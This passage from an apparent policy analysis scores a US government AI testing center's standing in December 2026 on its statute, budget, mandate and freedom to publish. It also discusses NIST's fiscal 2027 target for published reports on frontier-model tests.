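| Sense of lasting | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Open since 2023, but still without a statute | Kept, but insecure |
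| Real budget | Close to its 2024 value, with an increase stuck in Congress | Mostly kept |
| Mandate | Still tests for cyber and weapons risks, with less attention to everyday harms and more to China | Partly kept |
| Freedom to publish | Most public reports halted since June | Largely lost |

The mandate is the hardest to score because the center has gained subjects as well as lost them. The mandate can also change without a floor debate in Congress. NIST's budget submission describes part of the proposed expansion as "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", and the House committee's chip grants are in a report that accompanies a spending bill. A body with no statute takes much of its mandate from passages like these, which officials can rewrite every year.

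In April the president asked Congress to more than double the center's budget, but by June his officials had stopped most of its reports. The budget request alone was a poor guide to how visible the center would become. In November ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

NIST's submission also includes a target that outsiders can check. Its only performance measure for the expansion is the number of published reports on tests of frontier models. NIST planned to publish eight in fiscal 2027 with the new money and four without it. Even if Congress never provides the increase, the center has until the fiscal year ends on 30 September 2027 to publish four.
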